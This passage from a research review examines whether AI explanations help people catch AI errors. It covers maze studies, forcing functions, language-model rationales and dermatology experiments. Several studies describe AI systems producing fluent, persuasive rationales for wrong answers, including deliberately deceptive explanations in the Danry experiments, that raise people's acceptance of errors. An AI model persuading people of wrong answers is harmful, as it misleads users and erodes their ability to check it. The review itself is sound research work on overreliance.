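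The line had no detectable effect on W in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In 50 by 50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye, it lowered W and raised accuracy. Following the line is quick in a maze of any size, so its advantage over solving the maze by eye grows as mazes get larger.

When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which were harder to follow, W was higher than with the line and no different from W with no explanation. Making the mistakes more obvious lowered W. In one version the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong exit, although that group had only 15 people. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also lowered W.

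The effect of the reward fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the mistakes it would prevent. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking earns on average about 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. By the same reasoning, people will check less as AI improves. At 98% accuracy, checking would earn only 1 cent a maze at the higher rate, so W could rise even if the explanations and readers stayed the same.

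Fok and Weld, who also worked on Bansal's experiment, similarly argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached it. They compare the maze with NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to confirm. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia also lets a person quickly confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted words in a film review do not help in this way, because a person still has to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the film.

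Most important decisions are more like the film review than the maze. Nobody can verify today that a defendant will reoffend, and Fok and Weld point out that two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. Even in the maze, a legal path proves that an exit is right, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't show which exit is right. Fok and Weld add that inspecting the AI's reasons can fail when the AI is wrong for a reason that looks sensible, or when it is right for a bad reason, which may lead a careful reader to reject a correct answer.

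Fok and Weld's table of 29 tests fits their claim perfectly. In the 21 tests where people with AI did not outperform both the AI and unaided people, Fok and Weld judged that the explanation did not allow verification. They judged that it did in all five tests where people with AI outperformed both. The other three tests, which include Bansal's two kinds of task, showed a gain that might have come without explanations. A match this close deserves some suspicion, because Fok and Weld judged the explanations themselves, after proposing the theory and when the outcomes were already public. Their classification of outcomes is also open to dispute. They count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success for verification, but Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the studies in which people with AI did not outperform the AI.

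The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and measured how W changed. But the researchers also chose the errors, and every wrong explanation contained a flaw that anyone could see. A wrong written argument may not have such an obvious flaw.

### Do these ideas explain Bansal's result?

Both accounts explain why the explanations in Bansal's experiment did not help. Someone who reads two sentences in favour of option B still has to weigh options A, C and D, and only 2% of LSAT participants said they had used the explanations to check the AI. Highlights in a review save effort, and about three in ten of the people who mentioned using them said they read faster. But they save effort by letting people skip the rest of the review, and someone who stops at a highlighted opening sentence may miss the complaint at the end.

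Neither account by itself explains why W went up on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. The cost-benefit account predicts that when checking an explanation takes at least as much effort as doing the task, people will ignore the explanation and W will not change. That happened with the written maze directions. Something else must have made people more willing to accept wrong answers, and Fok and Weld separately observe that explanations tend to increase trust whether or not they are right. The kind of text may matter here, since an argument for option B gives readers a reason to believe B even if they never check it, while directions like "left, up, right" are tedious but not persuasive.

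The book reviews are a problem for both accounts. They used the same highlights as the beer reviews, and the two tasks took people about the same time, so checking should have taken about the same effort. Yet the top-one display raised W on beer and lowered it on books. Bansal suggests that people had already learned to distrust the AI, but that concerns their experience with a particular system, not the AI's explanation. The effort of checking therefore seems to determine whether an explanation can help, while the explanation's persuasiveness and the reader's experience with the AI affect how much harm it does when it can't.

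### Making people decide or wait first

Designers can try to make people check explanations if they won't do so unprompted. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's first impression. Their 199 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI recommended a swap and correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate 75% of the time.

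Two designs showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Three others each added a forcing measure that made people choose for themselves before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The three measures did not differ significantly, so Buçinca and colleagues report them together. The table gives results for picking the ingredient.

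| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (W) | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures lowered W by 16 points, or 0.36 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Their effect on correct answers when the AI was wrong was larger, at 0.66. But people without an AI still did much better on those meals than people who used one with the forcing measures.

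Accuracy over all the meals barely changed, so people must have lost some right answers when the AI was right. The figures imply that R fell from about 72% to about 67%. Discrimination (d') would then have risen from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people did not just become warier of all advice. The gain was no longer significant when Buçinca and colleagues counted the replacement as well as the ingredient. On that measure, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with a forcing measure and 30% without. Every group that saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment tests forcing only on explained advice and cannot show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

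The forcing designs had a smaller downside for users than their reputation suggests. On a five-point scale, users rated them significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72 and willingness to use the system often from 3.78 to 3.62, but neither change was significant. Trusting and liking the system more correlated with doing worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings would tend to pick the one that let more errors through. People who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire, gained more from the forcing designs. On the whole task, their share of right answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

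Forcing everyone to think about every case wastes effort where the AI is more reliable than the person. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to limit that effort to the cases that need it. They modelled how each participant made decisions, used the model to estimate that person's accuracy on similar cases, and compared the estimate with the AI's confidence. One approach was to encourage independent thought when the person was more likely to be right and to show the AI's answer first otherwise. In an experiment with 293 people who predicted strangers' incomes, strategies based on this comparison helped people rely on the AI more appropriately than showing its confidence alone did, especially when the AI was wrong. The method requires past cases with known answers, which a judge or a military commander may not have.

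Language models have since made it harder for forcing measures to work, because the models produce longer output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested these measures on plans, the steps that many AI tools now list before acting on a request. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

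Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. People who answered it accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions question may have reduced overreliance, the what-if question may have increased it, or both. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

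The statistics also conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback on the plans, but in a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. People were also less accurate on the plans with errors in the raw figures, but more accurate in the model. Both reversals would follow if the model actually predicted inaccurate feedback, and in that case the assumptions question led to more accurate feedback than the control. If the model predicted accurate feedback, as its description says, the question made people less accurate.

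### A recent test with car prices

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people, recruited through the website Prolific, each judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000. They could then change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half of them also saw a chart, with no prose explanation, of how much each feature of the car had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers tampered with the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

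Although people decided on their own answers first, over the 12 cars they switched on average about once from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and 0.6 times from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

Matschak and colleagues examine how explanations affect people by changing their impressions of the AI. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with following more wrong advice. This fits the idea that people hand over responsibility to an AI more easily when it gives a reason. When those beliefs were held constant, people who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice. The researchers therefore describe explanations as double-edged.

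The random assignment supports a much weaker claim, because it determined only who saw a chart and not who found the AI transparent. Someone generally well disposed to computers might rate an AI as transparent, competent and responsible all at once. Seeing a chart had a correlation of only 0.105 with following wrong advice and 0.039 with following right advice. Neither is distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200, so the direct evidence is that feature charts made little difference either way.

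### Pooled results

Single experiments can easily mislead, so it helps to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experimental studies. It compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

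*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a version of this analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding, reading and coding new studies with little human help. By October 2026 the gap had widened to 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap, so the change may be noise, but a wider gap would not be surprising. As AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks, and adding a person tends to lower accuracy on those tasks.

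These averages cover the partnership as a whole and do not compare explained advice with unexplained advice, so they cannot show whether explanations narrow or widen the gap.

### Short explanations and paid strangers

No participant in these experiments read a page of fluent argument from the AI advising them. The LSAT arguments came closest, and they were at most two sentences long. Highlights and feature charts point to evidence already on the screen, whereas a written rationale can introduce new claims and answer objections before the reader thinks of them. If explanations raise W by persuading people, longer and better prose could raise it further, but a longer argument also gives a careful reader more chances to notice mistakes.

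Most participants were crowd workers who had known the system for less than an hour and lost a few cents by being wrong. The maze results suggest that higher stakes would make people check more. Knowledge should help too, since Fok and Weld note that a person can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. A radiologist might notice that a highlighted patch lies outside the lung, which a crowd worker would miss. But a radiologist also has a queue of scans and may not learn for months whether a recommendation was right, while participants in Bansal's review experiments learned within seconds.

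The AI was also wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate, with error rates of 16% on Bansal's reviews, 25% on the meals and 50% on the cars. The researchers needed that many errors to measure W, since an AI that was wrong once in 100 cases would have given most participants no errors to catch. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, so W may be lower in these experiments than with a system that is nearly always right.

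## Experiments with language-model rationales on the public

Bansal's team had to write their arguments about LSAT questions by hand. A language model can now produce a fluent argument for any answer, right or wrong, so researchers can test written rationales on hundreds of people at little cost. Most recruit members of the public online, and most find that rationales make people more willing to accept recommendations, including wrong ones, but barely change the accuracy of their decisions. One small experiment, also with LSAT questions, found however that rationales helped people avoid wrong answers.

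### Strange facts, with and without reasons

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of reasons, with three links to web pages, or with both reasons and links. Participants saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but not search the web, and they did not learn whether their own answers were right.

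OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, wrote the rationales. The researchers asked it why a given answer was correct, so it argued for right and wrong answers in the same style. The table shows the acceptance rates and the d', c and overall accuracy calculated from them.

| What came with the answer | R | W | d' | c | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5% |
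| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6% |
| Rationale and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5% |

With a rationale and no links, people accepted 34 more of the 308 right answers and 14 more of the 308 wrong ones. The rise for wrong answers could be due to chance, although it agrees with Bansal's results on beer reviews and LSAT questions. The fall in c shows that people became much more willing to accept answers. Discrimination seems to improve a little, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers, so the improvement may not be real.

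A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes sense given how the researchers picked the questions. They wrote 32 from children's books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Most people would have answered these questions wrongly unaided. Much of the 78.2% therefore consists of mistakes that people would have made without Theta, and only the changes between displays show the displays' effect.

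At face value, a rationale with these effects would improve accuracy for any assistant that is right more than about 30% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to about 81%.

The rationales also made participants less likely to write down a follow-up question for Theta when given the option. When the answer was right, 71% wrote one if the answer came alone and 28% if it came with reasons. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 65% and 28%. A follow-up question is a useful sign of doubt, and the rationales made it less common whether or not the doubt was justified. Links also reduced follow-up questions, but less when the answer was wrong (47% wrote one) than when it was right (34%).

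Part of the effect may come from participants marking down answers that lacked reasons. Each participant saw some answers with reasons and some without, and 28 of them wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Another 29 wrote that they had done so when it gave no links. People whose chatbot explains every answer don't see that contrast, so explanations might have a smaller effect in ordinary use.

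### Links and contradictions

Links lowered W by ten points without a rationale and by six with one. They also raised R, so people did not simply become warier. Adding a rationale to an answer with links raised W by nearly nine points and R by only six or seven. Of the four displays, links without a rationale led to the highest share of correct decisions, although the lead over links with a rationale is too small to mean much.

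Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked every time they could. Those who clicked did better, though they had chosen to click and may have been more careful people anyway.

| Rationale and no-rationale answers combined | R | W |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet people who opened one still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Presumably many did not find the decisive fact or did not see that it contradicted Theta. W was also a little lower among people who saw links and ignored them, which may be chance, or the visible web addresses may have given them useful information.

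Kim and colleagues found that three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. In one, GPT-4o argued that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Another supported the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs but listed skin at 64% and lungs at 83%. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose rationale contradicted itself and 83.3% of those whose rationale was consistent.

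That difference supports the idea that a written argument can expose an error, but the effect is modest. About seven people in ten accepted the answer even though the contradictions were easy to see in texts of under 180 words. The comparison also rests on only three questions, and because the researchers did not insert the contradictions, the wrong answer may have been less tempting on those three for other reasons.

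In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT and could talk to it for as long as they liked. When its first reply was right, they ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed in 9 of 13. The researchers then had people try the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. People gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. The sample is tiny, but it gives little reason to expect that people will correct an error by continuing the conversation. Checking sources helped some participants. One had accepted ChatGPT's answer to a problem about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at a source and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

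### Longer, more persuasive and better-rated prose

If rationales raise W by persuading people, their length seems to be one of the features that persuades. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people consistently overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, uses the term "calibration gap" for the mismatch between what models know and what people think they know.

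The same study found that rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought people's estimates closer to its real accuracy and helped them better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This only works if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy to some degree. The experiment measured people's confidence in the answers, which may not translate directly into acceptance.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were while keeping their length roughly constant. Half of the 320 participants judged whether people in census data earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course. GPT-4o made predictions from the same facts and was right in roughly 70% of cases. The researchers used the model's own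 mistakes rather than inventing them.

One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a rationale from GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationale appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered their predictions that people would follow the AI more, and become less accurate, as the text became more persuasive. Instead, people followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral rationale than with the bare prediction. The increase for the mildly persuasive version was not significant, and acceptance was lower still for the extreme version. Neither accuracy nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

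When instructed to be extremely persuasive, the model used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. An ordinary explanation was the most effective of the three at winning agreement. Designers therefore cannot prevent overreliance just by banning manipulative language, because the plain explanations a model writes when asked for its reasons already win agreement.

Marusich and colleagues then ran exploratory analyses, which they had not planned in advance, to find out why people had followed the AI more without becoming more accurate. These results are suggestions for later experiments to test:

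- The rationales raised W at least as much as R, and in some cases more.
- People took longer to decide with the extremely persuasive text, and their times varied widely. The clock started only when the whole text had appeared, so the delay came on top of the time it took to unroll.
- About 30% of people in the bare-prediction and neutral groups were more accurate than the AI, against about 23% in the two persuasive groups. This difference was not significant.

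The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. When an AI is right 70% of the time, a rationale that raises both R and W by five points should raise accuracy by two points. Groups of 80 people judging 20 cases each are too small to show a gain of that size reliably. The experiment rules out a large gain or loss in accuracy, but not a small one.

In an older experiment, reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and people could change their rating. The researchers knew that half of the labels were wrong. About half of the participants also saw an explanation for each label by GPT-3, a model that was already obsolete when the study came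 out.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation for the wrong label added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these shifts. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The difference may simply arise because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move when the AI confirms it.

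Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that it would prove the label if it were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one. For true headlines wrongly labelled false, the effect of invalid logic was not significant.

A 2024 version of the same work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia statements. Trivia tests of this kind are hard to build, and one of the sample items is wrong. It labels the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This version also reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it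 more after a deceptive explanation. Because participants rated their own knowledge, this may reflect overconfidence more than expertise.

A rationale can be rated highly without helping readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested a method of explaining forecasts of a household's electricity use that had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence. They gave readers the explanations and five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast was. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Readers' confidence rose slightly, from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale in one test, and an explanation written for a different week raised it about as much.

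Those readers were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people, so the study is only indirect evidence about human readers. The researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked the models whether each forecast was reliable. The explanations reduced the share of corrupted forecasts that the models caught from 30% to 15%.

| Judging forecasts from good and corrupted data | Without rationale | With rationale |
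|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts called reliable (R) | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted forecasts called reliable (W) | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| d' | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| c | −1.08 | −1.58 |

Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the explanations made strange data look sensible, but a general shift towards answering "reliable" accounts for the whole result. The odds of that answer roughly tripled for good and corrupted forecasts alike, while d', which measures how well participants told the two apart, hardly changed. The shift changed far more answers on the corrupted forecasts because participants already rated nearly all the good ones reliable.

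### Exam questions and picture puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for rationales. The researchers gave 80 university science and engineering students ten LSAT questions with four options each. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 20 saw only its answers. The other three groups also saw, respectively, ChatGPT's explanations, its stated probability for each option, and the explanations that Bansal's team had prepared for their experiment.

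Students who saw ChatGPT's explanations accepted 89.2% of its right answers (R), the highest rate of any group. When ChatGPT was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only its answer. Cohen and colleagues call this error recovery. Students could reject a wrong answer without finding the right one, so the rate at which they accepted wrong answers (W) was at most 52.5% with the explanations and at most 72.5% without them.

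These figures imply that the students with explanations answered 72.5% of all questions correctly, well above ChatGPT's 60% on this set. It is unknown whether they also did better than unaided students would have, since every group saw ChatGPT's answers. The stated probabilities helped less than the explanations, and ChatGPT had often given its wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

The improvement in recovery is the difference between 38 correct answers out of 80 in one group and 22 out of 80 in the other. Each group had 20 students, who all faced the same four mistakes, so a single mistake with an unusually weak explanation could account for much of the improvement.

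Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which a person sees a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chooses the missing panel from eight. In an experiment with 100 students, seeing an AI's answer improved accuracy, but adding a written rationale, a heat map or probabilities did not significantly increase it further. The groups saw different sets of puzzles, chosen so that the AI behind each display was right on six out of ten. This makes small differences between the groups hard to interpret.

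Another 27 students solved the puzzles in stages, first on their own, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation. When they initially disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The sample was small and half of the explanations were heat maps, but there was no sign that explanations corrected mistakes.

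In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (2026), by Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, people identified dog breeds in photographs with the help of an AI and a heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced it. Adding a narrative by GPT-4o made people more confident and led them to accept more wrong identifications, without improving overall accuracy.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave participants LSAT questions and advice from a language model that was set up to be right half the time. Participants answered 36.0% of the questions correctly alone, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. After seeing the advice, they answered 46.1% correctly, which was less than if they had copied the model every time. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

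### Can readers check the reasons?

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest an explanation for these mixed results. Rationales should help when readers can easily check the reasons, and should mostly persuade when they cannot. All the evidence for an LSAT question is on the screen, so if a rationale states that option B assumes something the passage never mentions, the reader can check the passage, but nothing on the screen can settle whether a student passed a course.

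| Experiment | What readers could check the text against | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, rationale alone | Memory and the text itself | R up, W up slightly |
| Kim, links | Web pages | R up, W down |
| Marusich | Facts that do not settle the answer | Acceptance up, accuracy unchanged |
| Naiseh | A photograph | W up, accuracy unchanged |
| Cohen, LSAT | The passage and question | R up, recovery from errors up |
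| Cohen, puzzles | The grid of shapes | No significant gain |

The results mostly fit the pattern, but those for the puzzles are hard to explain. A claim that each row contains one more triangle than the last is as easy to check as a line through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers must make an effort to turn the words back into shapes, whereas LSAT questions are already in words. This is plausible, and it matches the finding that written maze directions worked worse than a drawn line. But it remains a guess, because the puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle rationales, sometimes miscounted the shapes, so the researchers had to supply the counts.

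Bansal's LSAT result is a bigger problem. Those participants could also check every claim against the passage, yet the arguments still raised W without improving overall accuracy. Cohen's students did better with ChatGPT's explanations than with those from Bansal's experiment. Both kinds accompanied the same passages and answers, so ease of checking cannot fully account for the results.

The content of the explanations probably matters too. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on each of the four LSAT options, whereas the visual-puzzle prompt asked only for the logic behind the chosen one. A student who doubted ChatGPT's choice could read its comments on the alternatives and perhaps notice that one of them fitted better. The LSAT explanations were therefore not one-sided, and the result may belong with the evidence on presenting the case for and against.

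The quality of the wrong arguments may also have differed. Bansal's were designed to be as polished as the right ones, but in Cohen's experiment ChatGPT was explaining its own mistakes, and some of its explanations may have been visibly strained. If so, wrong explanations convinced students less often, and a convincing explanation was better evidence of a right answer than it was in Bansal's experiment. A direct test would give people the same questions and the same wrong answers and vary only whether the text covers one option or all of them.

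Readers' ability also matters. Bo's participants could barely answer the questions without help, and people who cannot follow the logic of a passage cannot use the passage to check an argument. Cohen's participants were university students who earned 10 Israeli shekels, about three dollars, for every correct answer.

### What short online tasks can establish

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment, and Kim's team went further by showing each participant every type of response. Such comparisons are hard to make in a hospital or a command post, where cases differ and nobody may know the right answer for months.

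The levels of R and W do not carry over to other settings. AI advice was wrong 50% of the time in Kim's experiment and 40% in Cohen's, and the errors were chosen deliberately. Kim selected questions on which popular intuition is wrong, and Cohen selected hard ones that ChatGPT failed. The difference between a d' of −0.33 on one set of questions and a much higher d' on another may be due to the questions alone, so readers can safely compare d' between displays in one experiment but not between experiments.

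The models in these experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind the systems that people use in late 2026. Marusich and colleagues generated new rationales with more recent models, found them similar enough, and do not expect a very different pattern. But a quarter of GPT-4o's rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers a chance to notice. If newer models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, readers will lose one of the few cues that lowered W.

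Most participants saw one fixed text and could not reply to it, so the experiments show little about long conversations. Kim's think-aloud study allowed conversation but had only 16 participants.

Pay may be the strongest influence on whether people check. Kim's participants received a flat $3.75 however many questions they got right. Those who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1) for no extra pay. Someone looking up a medicine dose for a child has much more reason to open the link, so flat-fee tasks may understate how often people check when the answer matters to them.

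## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors can check a fluent argument against their training and their memory of past patients, while members of the public often have only common sense. Professionals seem harder to mislead, but they still accept many wrong recommendations. In one experiment, radiologists accepted wrong recommendations more than twice as often with one kind of text as with another.

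### Skin photographs and the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested lay people and physicians on similar work, diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under another title, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for that version.

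The lay group consisted of 623 people with no medical background. After a short tutorial on telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from moles (nevi), they each judged 12 photographs. A classifier, a program trained on labelled photographs, also made a prediction for each one. The researchers chose the photographs so that each person saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. In the main comparison, people answered once before seeing the prediction and again afterward.

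Everyone saw the classifier's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, or three similar photographs with the same diagnosis. Others saw a short bulleted rationale written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
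| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so the gain in accuracy when the AI was right equals the rise in R, the rate at which people agreed with it in those cases. The loss when it was wrong equals the rise in W, the rate at which they agreed with it in those cases. Both rises are measured from how often people's answers matched the AI's before they saw it. With every display, W rose by about 1.6 or 1.7 points for each point that R rose. The displays differed in how strongly they pushed people towards the AI, but hardly at all in how well they helped people choose when to follow it.

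Compared with the bare prediction, the rationale added 4.8 points to R and 6.5 to W. By the break-even formula, it improves accuracy when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The classifier was right on 83% of the photographs, so the rationale improved overall accuracy by about three points. But if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even rises to about 93%, and the rationale does more harm than good with this classifier.

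AI help mostly saved people from needless worry about harmless moles. It raised their accuracy on these moles (nevi) by about 11 points, but on melanomas by only half a point, which could be chance. Missing a melanoma is the more serious mistake, since it can kill, while a false alarm usually means a visit to a doctor.

The 58% break-even depends on two differences that were not statistically significant. These are the rationale's extra gain on right advice and its extra loss on wrong advice, both compared with the bare prediction. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on wrong advice about one time in nine. Xu and colleagues did find that when people saw a rationale, their accuracy depended significantly more on whether the AI was right. That supports the general claim that rationales made people follow the AI more closely, but the exact break-even could be a good deal higher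 or lower.

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had not made the diagnosis, so its reasons could not be the ones behind it. The prompt also told it to list only points it was certain of and say nothing else, which they acknowledge may have made the text sound confident.

The rationales often applied a real criterion to an ambiguous feature, and rarely described signs that were not there. The classifier labelled one harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, with the rationale that one half did not match the other. The tutorial had taught that asymmetry is a warning sign, and a participant who looked back at the photograph would probably have agreed with the observation, although the diagnosis was wrong.

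Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but lay people did not seem to notice the difference between well-rated and poorly rated ones. When the AI was right, people with poorly rated rationales gained about 9 to 12 points more than people with poorly rated heat maps or similar photographs. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, the rationales also weakened the link between how confident people were and whether they were right.

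### What the physicians' resistance amounts to

The second group consisted of 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. Their task was much harder. They saw a photograph and typed up to three diagnoses, with a list of 445 skin diseases to help them complete the names. The classifier was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians put the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their answers in 16.1%.

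AI help raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

The physicians were probably less gullible than the public, but their steady accuracy is poor evidence of this. Accepting a wrong answer lowers accuracy only when the person would otherwise have been right, as when a lay person abandons a correct judgment of a photograph. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is no less accurate. Since the physicians were right only about one time in nine without help, they could have accepted wrong advice often (a high W) without it showing up in the results.

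The same figures suggest that the physicians often passed over good advice. The AI was right in 79% of cases, while the physicians' first answer, given with AI help, was right in about 33%. Even if the AI was right in every case where the physicians' first answer was, they put its correct answer first at most 42% of the time. They included it among their three answers at most about 75% of the time.

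The rationale helped physicians least. It raised their first-answer accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the bare prediction, though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, physicians were about three points more accurate with the rationale than with the bare prediction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from nine points worse to 15 points better, so a moderate harm is still possible. Rationales improved physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a rationale and 0.08 without any AI.

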